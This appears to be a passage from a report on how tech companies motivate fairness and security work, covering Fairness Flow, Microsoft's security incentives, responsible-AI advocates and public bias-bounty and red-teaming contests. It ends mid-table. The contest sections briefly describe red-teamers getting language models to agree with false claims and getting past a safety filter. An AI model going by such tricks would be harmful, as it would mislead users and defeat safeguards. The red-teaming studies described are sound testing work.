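Fairness Flow is a code library that does much of the routine statistics in a bias test. As Facebook (2021) describes it, an engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers and each person's group, such as age or gender. The tool reports how well the model works for each group, how certain the results are, and how to interpret them. It can also repeat the test automatically after launch.

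*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explains the measures that Facebook's team preferred. The false-positive rates of a model that removes hate speech can differ between groups just because one group posts more hate speech, much as base rates caused a gap in the hiring audit. The team therefore looked at posts that the model only just decides to remove and checked what share of them really are hate speech. If the share is 80% for posts in one language and 60% for posts in another, the model removes posts in the second language on weaker evidence.

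Models learn from posts that people have labelled, so the labels may be biased too. Fairness Flow compares ordinary labels with those of experts, using a method from psychology called signal detection theory. The method separates how hard a group's posts are to judge from how strict the labellers are. In its standard form, it converts each rate r into z(r), the point on a bell curve with a share r of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

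sensitivity = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

threshold = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

High sensitivity means labellers can easily tell hate speech from harmless posts. A low threshold means they flag posts on little evidence. Here are made-up results for three dialects.

| Dialect | Hate speech that labellers catch | Harmless posts that they flag | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
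| B | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Labellers wrongly flag 31% of harmless posts in each of dialects B and C, but for different reasons. They understand B as well as A but judge it more strictly, so clearer instructions might help. They judge C by the same standard as A but understand it less well, so the company may need labellers who speak it.

An engineer who likes statistics might well enjoy this work. But Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that Fairness Flow was "a very standard process" and questioned whose judgement the expert labels represented. Facebook acknowledged that expert labels can be biased and that the tool cannot determine what is fair.

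### Who built it and who used it

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes the team behind Fairness Flow, based on interviews with the team's leader, other executives, and current and former employees, many of them anonymous. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through the company, set up the team of five in April 2018, after it was revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the data of tens of millions of users. One founding member, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of the tool with her.

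All five were interested in how algorithms affect society, and on Hao's account that interest got the tool started. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help the company grow. In August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made AI bias the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff. Hao concludes that Facebook wanted to protect its growth from regulation. Facebook denies this and says it built the team because it was the right thing to do.

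Facebook had thousands of models running by then and had tested almost none for bias. Nearly two years later, in July 2020, Relman Colfax's *Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit* described Fairness Flow as a voluntary pilot, open to only some teams, that had seen limited use. In one case, engineers used it to check whether a model worked across languages and regions. The model picked out risky political posts for human review during India's 2019 elections. If the model had underestimated the risk in one region, Facebook would have assigned too few reviewers there.

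By March 2021, the tool was open to all product teams. Instagram was using it to fill in model cards and aimed to have a card for every model by the end of 2022. Facebook's account does not give the share of models that engineers had tested. The low use in 2020 is weak evidence that engineers found the work boring, because many of them did not yet have access.

### What Facebook rewarded

Hao reported that none of the teams working on the news feed, advertising or other products had to test their models for fairness, and that pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. Engagement is how much people use the site, for example by liking or sharing posts. Teams first tried each new model on a small group of users, and Facebook discarded it if it reduced engagement too much. An engineer could therefore fix a bias and still have the model discarded because the fix reduced likes.

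A former AI researcher told Hao his team had found that users who posted melancholy content could see more and more of it, which might make their mental health worse. The team proposed that the models should not maximise engagement alone for these users, but the company's leaders hesitated. Employees' reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that met resistance. Facebook said it could find no record of the proposal. If the account is right, even researchers who had found a hard problem and cared about it had good reason to work on something else.

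Facebook also described Fairness Flow as optional. The company said that it eventually wanted to require fairness assessments, but that no single metric suits every product and its tools did not yet cover every kind of model. Bakalar and colleagues add that imposing a statistical definition of fairness on individual models can hurt the groups it should protect.

One of Hao's examples supports that concern. Members of Facebook's policy team blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. They thought a fair model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. But under Fairness Flow's guidelines, a model should flag more posts from whichever side posts more misinformation. If Facebook had made fairness tests compulsory without settling this disagreement, the policy team might have used them to block more such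 models. A spokesperson denied that the team's interventions formed a pattern.

But Facebook could have required teams to run a test and explain the result without dictating which metric to use. Relman Colfax urged the company to make testing and basic guidance mandatory without waiting for experts to agree.

On the day Hao's article appeared, Facebook (2021) wrote in a post about its fairness research that fairness "is not simply about checking a box" and that even the most sophisticated engineers find the problems hard to fix. Facebook described the work much as supporters of a technical framing recommend, but its fairness tool was voluntary and its pay rewarded other things. The post was for the public, though, so it is weak evidence of how engineers would respond to this framing.

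### A bonus for progress on social issues

Facebook had already tried to change what it rewarded employees for. In February 2019, Zuckerberg told them that bonuses would depend partly on the company's progress on major social issues, such as misinformation and hate speech. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that the old formula had six factors, including user growth and how much people shared. The new goals also covered building better products, supporting businesses and explaining the company's work to the public.

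Facebook assigned no weights to these goals and left the formula to a committee. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, said there was no easy way to measure progress. The company tracked figures such as how many fake accounts it removed each day, but that number can rise because Facebook has become better at finding them or because people are creating more.

A bonus based on the whole company's progress also gives each employee very little reason to change. If full success added $2,000 to everyone's bonus, and each of the nearly 36,000 employees contributed equally, one employee's work would raise her own bonus by about six cents. Her manager's opinion of her projects would matter far more.

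Little is known about the effect of the change. Two years later, Hao found that incentives were still tied to engagement and growth, which suggests that the change made little difference to product teams. But hardly any engineer could have earned more by running a bias test, so this finding does not show that rewards are ineffective.

Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to teams working on generative AI. Specialists who sit with a product team may hear about problems earlier, but they may also have to meet the same launch targets as the people whose work they question. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and other risk reviews of new features. Meta said people would still handle new and complex cases.

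### Microsoft makes security part of every review

In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including senior US officials. In January 2024, Microsoft revealed that Russian hackers had read its executives' email, and it later said they had accessed some of its source code. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said senior leaders should be accountable for fixing it.

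GeekWire published Microsoft's response. In May, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying new features. Microsoft also said it would base part of senior executives' pay on security. From August, every employee had to set a security priority and discuss progress with a manager, usually two or three times a year. All employees shared some duties and could add others that suited their role.

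Microsoft did not say how much of a bonus depended on security. An internal document quoted by The Verge Today called security "a key input" in managers' recommendations for rewards, and an employee who neglected it could miss out on a promotion or a pay rise. This incentive was much more personal than Facebook's bonus because it was based on what each employee had done.

For executives, the reward for security was modest compared with their total pay. According to Microsoft's 2025 statement to shareholders, financial results determined 70% of Nadella's target cash bonus and operational performance determined 30%. The board awarded 117% of the target for the financial part and 151.67% for the operational part. *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise* puts the bonus at $9.56 million and reports that security counted towards executive pay for the first time that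 year. The operational part works out at about $3.4 million, and security was only one of the things it covered. His total pay was about $96 million. It fell to $90.6 million in 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes to weaker Xbox revenue.

### Training, protections and breaches

Microsoft's progress reports contain many large numbers, but these measure different things. The examples below come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026).

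| What the number measures | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | More than 99% of full-time employees completed compulsory training | Whether they work differently afterwards |
| Protection | Logins that resist phishing cover 99.97% of pairs of users and devices | Whether attackers find another way in |
| Outcome | None given | Whether breaches have become rarer or smaller |

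The protections are much better evidence than the training. If a thief tricks an employee into revealing a password, a login that also requires a physical key will usually keep the thief out, whether or not the employee paid attention to the training. Microsoft also removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, though much of this work was probably dull.

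It is hard to say how much the review rule contributed to this. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security for 11 months. An engineer whose manager assigns her to remove old apps all year will do so whether or not her review covers security. But the rule may have made managers more willing to assign people to the work.

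Microsoft has not yet met all its security objectives. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three have reached their target, three are nearly there and 12 have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* notes that an earlier report had 28 objectives. If there are still 28, ten are not in any of these groups.

Even a count of breaches would be hard to interpret. Serious breaches are rare, so a year without one could be luck, and some are discovered only long afterwards. Attackers also now use AI to find weaknesses faster, so Microsoft could have the same number of breaches as before and still be better protected.

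### Whether reward matters more than interest

The two cases differ too much to show that Microsoft succeeded because it used rewards and Facebook failed because it relied on engineers' interest. Security failures are easier to notice than biased results, and engineers agree more about what makes a system secure than about what makes a model fair. Microsoft changed its instructions, staffing, training and management along with its reviews. Without breach figures, its success is certain only in security activity and protections, not in preventing breaches.

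A comparison within Facebook avoids some of these problems. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission. As Relman Colfax explains, the settlement required Facebook to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch and to record its decisions. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. By 2020, Facebook said thousands of people were working on privacy projects. Its process for consulting experts on fairness, however, was still a voluntary pilot run by a small group.

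Privacy reviews involve plenty of paperwork, and engineers have no obvious reason to find them more interesting than Fairness Flow. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a regulator required the privacy reviews. Privacy law was also better developed, so Facebook had a clearer idea of what to check. The comparison supports the view that obligations and penalties determine whether a company does the work everywhere. It provides less evidence about whether employees do the work well, which may depend more on their interest.

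### When targets produce box-ticking

The usual objection to targets is that people do only what the target measures. Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's head of personnel, anticipated this when she told employees that the new priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". Her statement does not prevent box-checking, because an employee who rarely handles sensitive systems still has to write something, and a busy manager may accept it whatever it says.

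Microsoft had run a similar scheme for diversity. Fortune (2023) reported that every employee had to set a diversity goal, which could be as simple as attending a learning event. One employee who supported the aim called the requirement "completely insincere and performative", according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a copy of an article from The Verge. That is one person's view, but it is an understandable response to a goal that employees can meet by attending an event.

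Microsoft dropped the diversity requirement in November 2025, after the Trump administration had turned against such programmes. It also simplified the security rule. Employees no longer have to answer a set question about how they made Microsoft more secure, but at least one of their goals must still concern security. Dropping the question may reduce box-ticking, or it may only reduce attention to security. The change also points to a weakness of rewards, since a company can withdraw them. An engineer who tests for bias because she finds the problem interesting may carry on after the requirement has gone.

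Fairness targets would be easier to game than many security targets. Suppose Facebook had paid engineers for every model that passed a Fairness Flow test. The tool's guidelines offered four definitions of fairness, so an engineer could test a model against all four and report the best result. If the model had a 50% chance of meeting each definition, and the results were independent, it would meet at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The engineer could also compare only large groups, for which the model had plenty of training data. Documentation targets, which Deng and colleagues also found in their 2026 review, are even easier to meet without reducing any harm.

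A company can make this harder by choosing the metric and groups before the engineer sees the results and having someone outside her team check a sample of the tests. It could also reward her for finding a problem, since a bonus for passing gives her a reason not to look hard.

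## How advocates inside large technology companies argue for the work

Many companies have no fairness target, so a team may work on fairness only because a colleague argued for it. Researchers call such colleagues responsible-AI (RAI) advocates. They often advocate for the work on top of a different job. Advocates make their case repeatedly and learn which arguments fail, so they would probably have noticed if calling fairness a hard technical problem reliably persuaded engineers.

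For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who described themselves as advocates. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. Eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and eight raised concerns that came up in their ordinary work. The researchers asked how they had argued for the work, what resistance they had met and what advice they would give others. From 184 interview passages, the researchers identified 14 strategies for dealing with five challenges.

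| Challenge | What advocates do |
|---|---|
| Colleagues know little about responsible AI | Speak up in meetings; give examples of failures; adapt the message to each audience |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to existing policy; appeal to values they already hold |
| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Act as partners; stress shared goals; avoid the term RAI; talk through how a system could go wrong |
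| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Bring together people with different expertise; put concerns in short, concrete documents |
| Nobody is sure how to fix a problem | Accept small improvements; ask other advocates for help |

None of the 14 strategies appeals to an engineer's interest in hard problems.

### Fear, business value and policy

Advocates often describe an embarrassing failure that colleagues know from inside the company or from the news, and offer to help the team avoid another one. The tactic goes back to at least late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Some interviewees were asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem.

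Some advocates use stories from their own lives, which can be more persuasive but also riskier. One advocate grew up in East Africa and noticed cultural gaps in products that others missed. Early in their career, they presented a responsible-AI goal to an executive and argued that customers cared about it. The executive took the presentation as an accusation that the company's technology was racist, and rejected the premise.

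Advocates make the business argument that people prefer products they trust, so responsible AI helps a company compete, but this is hard to prove. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One had been an intern at a company that made its money from engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by letting harmful activity spread than by slowing it down. The evidence had to be so concrete that it amounted to predicting the future, and he never saw any such evidence.

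Advocates can point to company policy where it exists. One described a review committee that could block the launch of products that fell below a minimum standard. But many advocates prefer not to mention policy if another argument might work. One compared policy to a hammer and recommended tapping the nail gently first, hoping someone else would finish the job.

### Borrowing from privacy and changing the name

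Engineers already accept that privacy and security are part of their work, so advocates present responsible AI as an extension of that work. One advocate pointed out to a team that its decision not to run an AI feature on confidential emails was a responsible-AI measure, because it protected people's privacy. The team had thought of responsible AI as an addition to its work, and learned that it was already doing some of it.

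Other advocates have used the privacy team's procedures as well as its reputation. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, studied 23 practitioners at 17 companies. One data scientist wrote a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. Every team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching an AI feature. The data scientist and a teammate got the fairness questions added to that form, so they no longer had to persuade anyone to answer them.

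Afterwards, more and more people from other teams said they wanted to work on fairness too. At least some people at this company became interested after the requirement was introduced, whereas the argument about grunt work depends on engineers becoming interested before they do more of the work. This is one participant's account, though, and public attention to fairness may have been growing at the same time.

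Some advocates avoid the term "responsible AI". One talks to product teams about good design for users instead, and thinks this helps. Another found that the term made some colleagues so hostile that they spent more energy opposing the task than doing it would have taken. This advocate now asks teams to imagine three things that could go wrong over the next year and work out how to prevent them, without calling the exercise a responsible-AI workshop. A participant in the study by Ali and colleagues said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product.

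Renaming the work is the clearest example of framing in these interviews, because the work itself can stay exactly the same. Advocates who rename it believe that wording matters, but none of the studies compared teams that heard different words, so the advocates could be wrong about how much it helps. They make fairness sound like ordinary work by calling it part of good design, while supporters of a technical framing recommend calling it a hard research problem, which makes it sound special.

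### Appeals to engineers

Only three of the 22 advocates in the 2025 study worked in engineering or data science. Ten worked in product management, and many of their examples involve executives. One advocate showed leaders a table of 50 responsible-AI tasks, each marked in red as barely started, and explained how many people and how much time it would take to improve them. An executive who controls a budget needs that information far more than an explanation of why error rates are hard to estimate.

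The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues covers engineers in more detail because it examined how people in different roles work together on fairness. Three participants had organised hackathons, short events where teams work intensively on a problem, because engineers know and enjoy the format. Two data scientists from other companies heard about one of these events during the study and wanted to try something similar.

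Another participant, a product manager, gave each model a score from 1 to 10 and marked it down if nobody had analysed its fairness. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager explained.

Hackathons and scores both appeal to engineers' tastes, so they are the closest these studies come to a technical framing. But a hackathon changes the task, a low score is a mild penalty, and neither tactic involves telling engineers how difficult the problem is. Other participants who relied on numbers worried that they were misrepresenting the subject. One said that figures from fairness software lose much of the nuance and are often a poor measure of the harm people experience.

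Engineers do not always want a puzzle, either. When an interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study recommended fairness software, engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%. They seem to have wanted to finish the task and move on, although a clear goal can also make a problem more attractive. There was often no good answer, because the right threshold depends on what fairness means for that particular model.

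Some evidence supports the idea that engineers underestimate the work. A data scientist in the 2023 study complained that teams think fairness analysis is as simple as taking figures from a table and running a test. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a colleague asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the first. Wang and colleagues may therefore be right that somebody needs to make the difficulty clear.

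But the difficulty these practitioners describe is largely in deciding what to analyse and thinking about how people will use the system. A research scientist in the same study said that engineers and data scientists tend to walk out of such discussions and leave others to settle the principles. Telling them that this part of the work is hard might not persuade them to take part.

A technical framing might also attract engineers for reasons other than interest. Some of the people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said their companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An engineer at such a company might turn a fairness problem into a sophisticated modelling project to improve her chances of promotion, even if removing one input from the model would work just as well. Her manager would think she had become interested in fairness, when she had been attracted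 by the reward.

### Launch dates, rewards and personal risk

The people interviewed in 2019 had trouble getting credit for the work. Eleven of the 26 volunteered their time, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Most companies measured employees by revenue or by figures such as clicks and new users, and performance reviews did not cover responsible AI. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to launch.

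By the time Ali and colleagues did their study, more companies had specialists, but product launches still came first. Interviewees' colleagues were mostly friendly. One interviewee said everyone claimed to want to help, and another said nobody was hostile but teams felt they had to get the product out. People may say they are happy to help when they are not, so some may still have found the work boring. But these accounts suggest that many teams would have put the launch first even if they had found the fairness work fascinating.

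Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made persuasion harder because an advocate could spend months winning over a manager who was then replaced.

Advocates also took personal risks. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch. He would have had to tell the team to stop, but he lacked the seniority to make that decision and would have had no protection if he became a whistleblower. Interviewees said people from marginalised groups often faced more of this pressure. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst experiences.

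Advocates reported much the same strain in 2025. One described planning the work in spare time, arguing for it, and then asking for resources and being turned down repeatedly, which "hurts your self-esteem". Many had taken up the work because they cared about it personally, which made the setbacks worse, and several doubted that they could keep going.

Another advocate complained that leaders say they love responsible AI but leave it out of their OKRs (objectives and key results), the written goals by which many technology companies judge teams. People also got little recognition for doing the work. Duran and colleagues point out that this empty praise added to the strain.

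Some advocates save their energy by working mainly with people who already care. Ali and colleagues had found the same habit, and reported that some specialists gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This is sensible for the advocate, but the engineers who find responsible-AI work dull are then the least likely to hear any argument for it, including that it is technically interesting.

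### Documentation becomes a performance target

A few companies have started to set the targets that advocates want. Deng and colleagues report in their 2026 review that good documentation for the continuous evaluation of models now counts towards some practitioners' key performance indicators. They write that this keeps people working on documentation even though it takes a lot of labour. Previously, people who documented their models usually did so on their own initiative and without reward.

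Engineers find documentation one of their most tedious tasks, and the companies apparently got more of it done by rewarding it, without making it more interesting. But the evidence is thin. The review mentions several studies and cites only two, and it doesn't compare practitioners who have such a target with similar ones who don't. It also describes other workplaces where documentation has become a formality that people complete to satisfy a rule.

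### The four motivators in the 2026 review

Deng and colleagues looked across their 161 studies for ways to get more support for responsible AI, and found four main ones.

- **Less effort:** tools that fit into engineers' existing work and explain which test to use.
- **Long-term profit and reputation:** the argument that responsible products keep customers' trust and avoid later costs.
- **User demand:** evidence that customers are asking for the work. In some companies, efforts to explain models' decisions gained support only after customers had asked for explanations.
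- **Regulation:** the need to comply with current laws and prepare for future ones.

These motivators closely resemble the advocates' arguments, and technical interest is again missing. The first is even that the work will be easier, which is the opposite of a technical challenge.

The reviewers also warn about appealing to profit. Practitioners in many of the studies thought such appeals produced superficial compliance more often than real change, and some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity. Presenting the work as a technical challenge might avoid this, since an engineer who wants to solve a problem has some reason to check whether her solution works.

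More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, so the problem is almost certainly widespread. The reviewers attribute it mainly to the pursuit of profit and the fast pace of the industry, which leave too little time, money and staff. In some studies, practitioners said that many colleagues avoid responsible AI because of these shortages and choose projects with more resources. Making the work sound more exciting would not give these colleagues the staff they need, though a manager might mistake their avoidance for boredom.

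The review is much weaker evidence about what would raise the priority of the work. In it, 106 of the studies used interviews, 28 used surveys, and two ran controlled experiments. The reviewers do not name those two, but one is probably Boyd's experiment with datasheets, because their references include her paper on it. The references do not include the trial by Cowgill and colleagues, most of whose participants were students, or the experiment in which Nahar and colleagues gave practitioners stories about AI harms. Even with these added, there would be only a handful of relevant experiments, and none tested a technical framing.

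### Why nobody mentions technical interest

One explanation is that the appeal doesn't work. Advocates have had years to try different arguments, which they adapt carefully to each audience, and they share what they learn through their networks. If engineers had responded strongly to hearing that fairness was a hard problem, the news should have spread.

The other explanation is that few advocates have tried appealing to engineers' technical interest, or that researchers haven't asked them about it. Most advocates in the 2025 study were not engineers and spent much of their time trying to convince managers. Neither Duran and colleagues nor Rakova and colleagues list technical interest among their interview topics. Rakova and colleagues did ask about performance reviews and incentives, so it is no surprise that their interviewees talked about rewards.

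A rough calculation shows how much the results depend on whether interviewers asked about technical interest directly. Suppose a fifth of all advocates appeal to technical interest. If all of those who do mentioned it in interviews, the chance that none of 22 advocates would bring it up is 0.8²², or less than 1%. If only a third of them mentioned it without a direct question, the chance would be about 22%. The true figure could be higher, because 16 of the 22 worked at one company and may have learned their arguments from each other. Duran and colleagues also describe only one or two examples of each strategy, so an advocate may have mentioned technical interest without it appearing in the paper.

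A finding's absence from the review is even less informative. The reviewers cite the study by Wang and colleagues on other matters but leave its grunt-work finding out of their four motivators. They may have left similar findings out of their summary of other studies too.

The second explanation therefore seems more likely. The interviews make it doubtful that technical interest has a large effect on managers, because advocates argue with managers constantly and rely on other arguments, but they provide much less evidence about engineers. A researcher could learn more by asking advocates whether they have ever told an engineer that a fairness problem was technically hard, and what the engineer did next.

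## Twitter's bias bounty and later public contests

Some advocates use hackathons to turn fairness work into a competition among colleagues. Public contests also let strangers compete, an idea borrowed from security, where companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting weaknesses in their software. Twitter ran the first such contest for bias in 2021. In Tech Monitor, Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, welcomed "the prospect of shifting the priorities of existing engineering/hacker communities".

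A contest, like a hackathon, changes the task. Entrants don't fill in a template or delay a launch, and they can stop whenever they like.

### Complaints about cropped photos

From January 2018, Twitter used a model to crop photos for previews. The model gave each point in a photo a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there first, and Twitter cropped around the highest-scoring point. The model had learned from recordings of people's eye movements. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) notes that the people in such recordings are often college students. Twitter was using the model on a service with about 200 million daily users.

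In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted that Twitter's image cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests over the weekend, without pay. Twitter's ethics team then investigated for four months and found that the model tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. The company published its analysis, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), and in May 2021 began showing standard-sized photos uncropped on phones.

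### A week to find something new

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, had got the idea for a contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Her team had about four weeks to organise one. The team was enthusiastic but also needed senior support. It had to settle questions with the legal, security and marketing departments, and product lead Jutta Williams said it helped to remind people that the chief technology officer was on board.

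Twitter (2021) accepted entries between 30 July and 6 August from anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. Entrants received the model and the cropping code. They had to show a harm that Twitter's own analysis had missed, explain why it mattered, and supply code so the judges could reproduce the harm.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how the judges scored entries. They first awarded points based on the type of harm. Harms from ordinary photos earned more than harms that required doctored ones. Insulting, stereotyping or under-representing a group earned more than damage to people's reputation, finances or mental health. The judges then multiplied the points according to criteria that included how severe the harm was, how many people it affected, how clearly the entrant had demonstrated it, and how creative the entry was.

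The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of this but objected to giving extra points to biases that affected more people. Suppose a bias starts with 20 points, multiplied by 1.5 if it affects millions of people and by 1 if it affects thousands. The same bias would score 30 points if it harmed women and 20 if it harmed trans people, so an entrant who wanted to win would look for bias against women.

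Eight entries had arrived by the time Williams went to bed on the last day, and about 32 by the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to read them all before the judges chose the winners.

| Prize | Winner | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student | The model preferred slim, young, light-skinned and feminine faces |
| Second, $1,000 | HALT AI, a company | It sometimes cropped out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs |
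| Third, $500 | Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher | It favoured Latin script over Arabic |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable, $1,000 | An anonymous entrant | Adding a border to a photo could get round the cropping |

Kulynych generated realistic pictures of people with different features and compared the model's scores for them, much as auditors compare CVs that differ only in the name. He told The Next Web (*Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021) that a week was too short for rigorous work, but he thought this was partly an advantage because a quick report can warn a company years before anyone has full proof.

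He also pointed out that many algorithms do harm while working as their designers intended. If an algorithm spreads clickbait because clickbait keeps people on the site, it has no bug for an entrant to report.

### What happened at Twitter afterwards

The contest changed little in the product, because Twitter had already stopped using the model for most photos. According to a news report that Hi-Network reposted, Twitter said the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". The company expected to use the findings to teach other teams about building responsible models. Twitter had made the repair earlier, after unpaid and unorganised complaints in 2020.

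Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, but Twitter never held another. VentureBeat reported that the company dismissed her entire team in mass layoffs in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk took over. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she later complained that people mistook the work of ethics teams for a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. Her team had published a paper, shared its code and presented its results at a hacking conference. Fairness work could hardly be presented more technically, but this did not save the team. The layoffs affected much more than ethics, however, so they are weak evidence of how engineers saw the work.

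### Cheap labour and publicity

Critics thought Twitter had gained a lot for $7,000 in prizes. As Kucenko and colleagues recount, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch called the cropping model relatively unimportant. The algorithms that arranged users' timelines and targeted advertising stayed closed. About 25 entrants won nothing, and if 30 people had each worked for 20 hours, the prizes would have averaged less than $12 an hour. Another critic, Lopez, argued that Twitter could claim to be transparent without letting entrants see properly how the model worked.

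Chowdhury replied that people had been testing companies' systems for years without reward, so companies were already "essentially getting free labor". A bounty at least pays some of these people. This is a good answer for the five winners but a weaker one for everyone else, including the users who had found the original problem. The Algorithmic Justice League complained that Twitter gave those users neither credit nor money.

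The charge that Twitter wanted publicity is less convincing, since much of the publicity was bad. NBC News called the algorithm "ageist, ableist and Islamophobic" as well as racist. Companies considering their own contests would have seen this coverage.

Two of Twitter's organisers, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, later helped write a more critical account, which grew out of a workshop on harms to queer people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, 2023) concludes that bounties cannot be effective unless the communities at risk own them, partly because companies have little incentive to act on the results.

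### Two thousand people at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON tried to make language models give false, biased or unsafe answers. Eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes the short sessions in which participants attempted as many of the 21 challenges as they could. The winners received a graphics processor, so probably very few people came for the prize.

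According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful approaches looked much like ordinary use. For instance, a participant could get a model to agree with a false claim by sounding sure of it, so a user who sincerely believed the claim could do the same by accident.

The White House supported the event and, as quoted by NewsGuard, wanted it to help companies "take steps to fix issues found in those models". The event probably fell short of that aim. AI Village, one of the organisers, later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the event "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" and that developers had trouble using the findings on a large scale. Participants enjoyed writing the 165,000 messages, but sorting through them afterwards was additional work.

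### Paying for better evidence

The 2024 event tried to get more useful reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days testing OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the model did not behave as its model card said it would. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available, an average of about $15 per participant.

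Participants had to show that a failure was systematic, because a language model can give a single bad answer by chance. This frustrated many participants who were used to security, where one successful break-in proves a system is vulnerable. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for an interesting single example and kept the $500 award for systematic evidence. Participants responded by mass-producing examples of one familiar kind, tricks for getting past the safety filter. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for those.

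One security engineer's earnings show the effect of these rules. He started with single tricks, was annoyed when the judges stopped paying for them, and then gathered enough evidence to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He made $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the prize money. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards, and would not have done the more careful work if the judges had kept paying for single tricks.

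This is the best evidence from any of the contests on how interest and reward work together. The engineer was interested from the start, but his interest led him to the exciting part of the job. He took up the slower part when the money moved to it. Most other participants also preferred to attack the safety filter, although they could have checked plenty of duller claims in the model card. But this is only one man's story, and the judges also spent a lot of time explaining to him what they wanted.

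The event led to at least one immediate change. A policy researcher noticed that the model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes wrongly. The organisers rewrote the card to rule out that use, but the model could still give legal advice to anyone who had not read the card. McGregor and colleagues promised only that the next versions of the model and its filter would benefit from the reports.

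The contest still required grunt work. The organisers had 200 reports to judge, and they compare judging each one to a small peer review. They also ran what amounted to a help desk. AI agents can now write plausible reports much faster than people can check them, so a company that held such a contest today would probably have even more to read.

### Smaller contests up to 2026

In November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues searched for contests that paid outsiders to find bias. They identified five programmes, all American. One was Twitter's, and another was a private service from the security firm Bugcrowd, which pays vetted researchers to find biases in its customers' models and pays more for more severe ones. The table lists the other three.

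| Contest | Task | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
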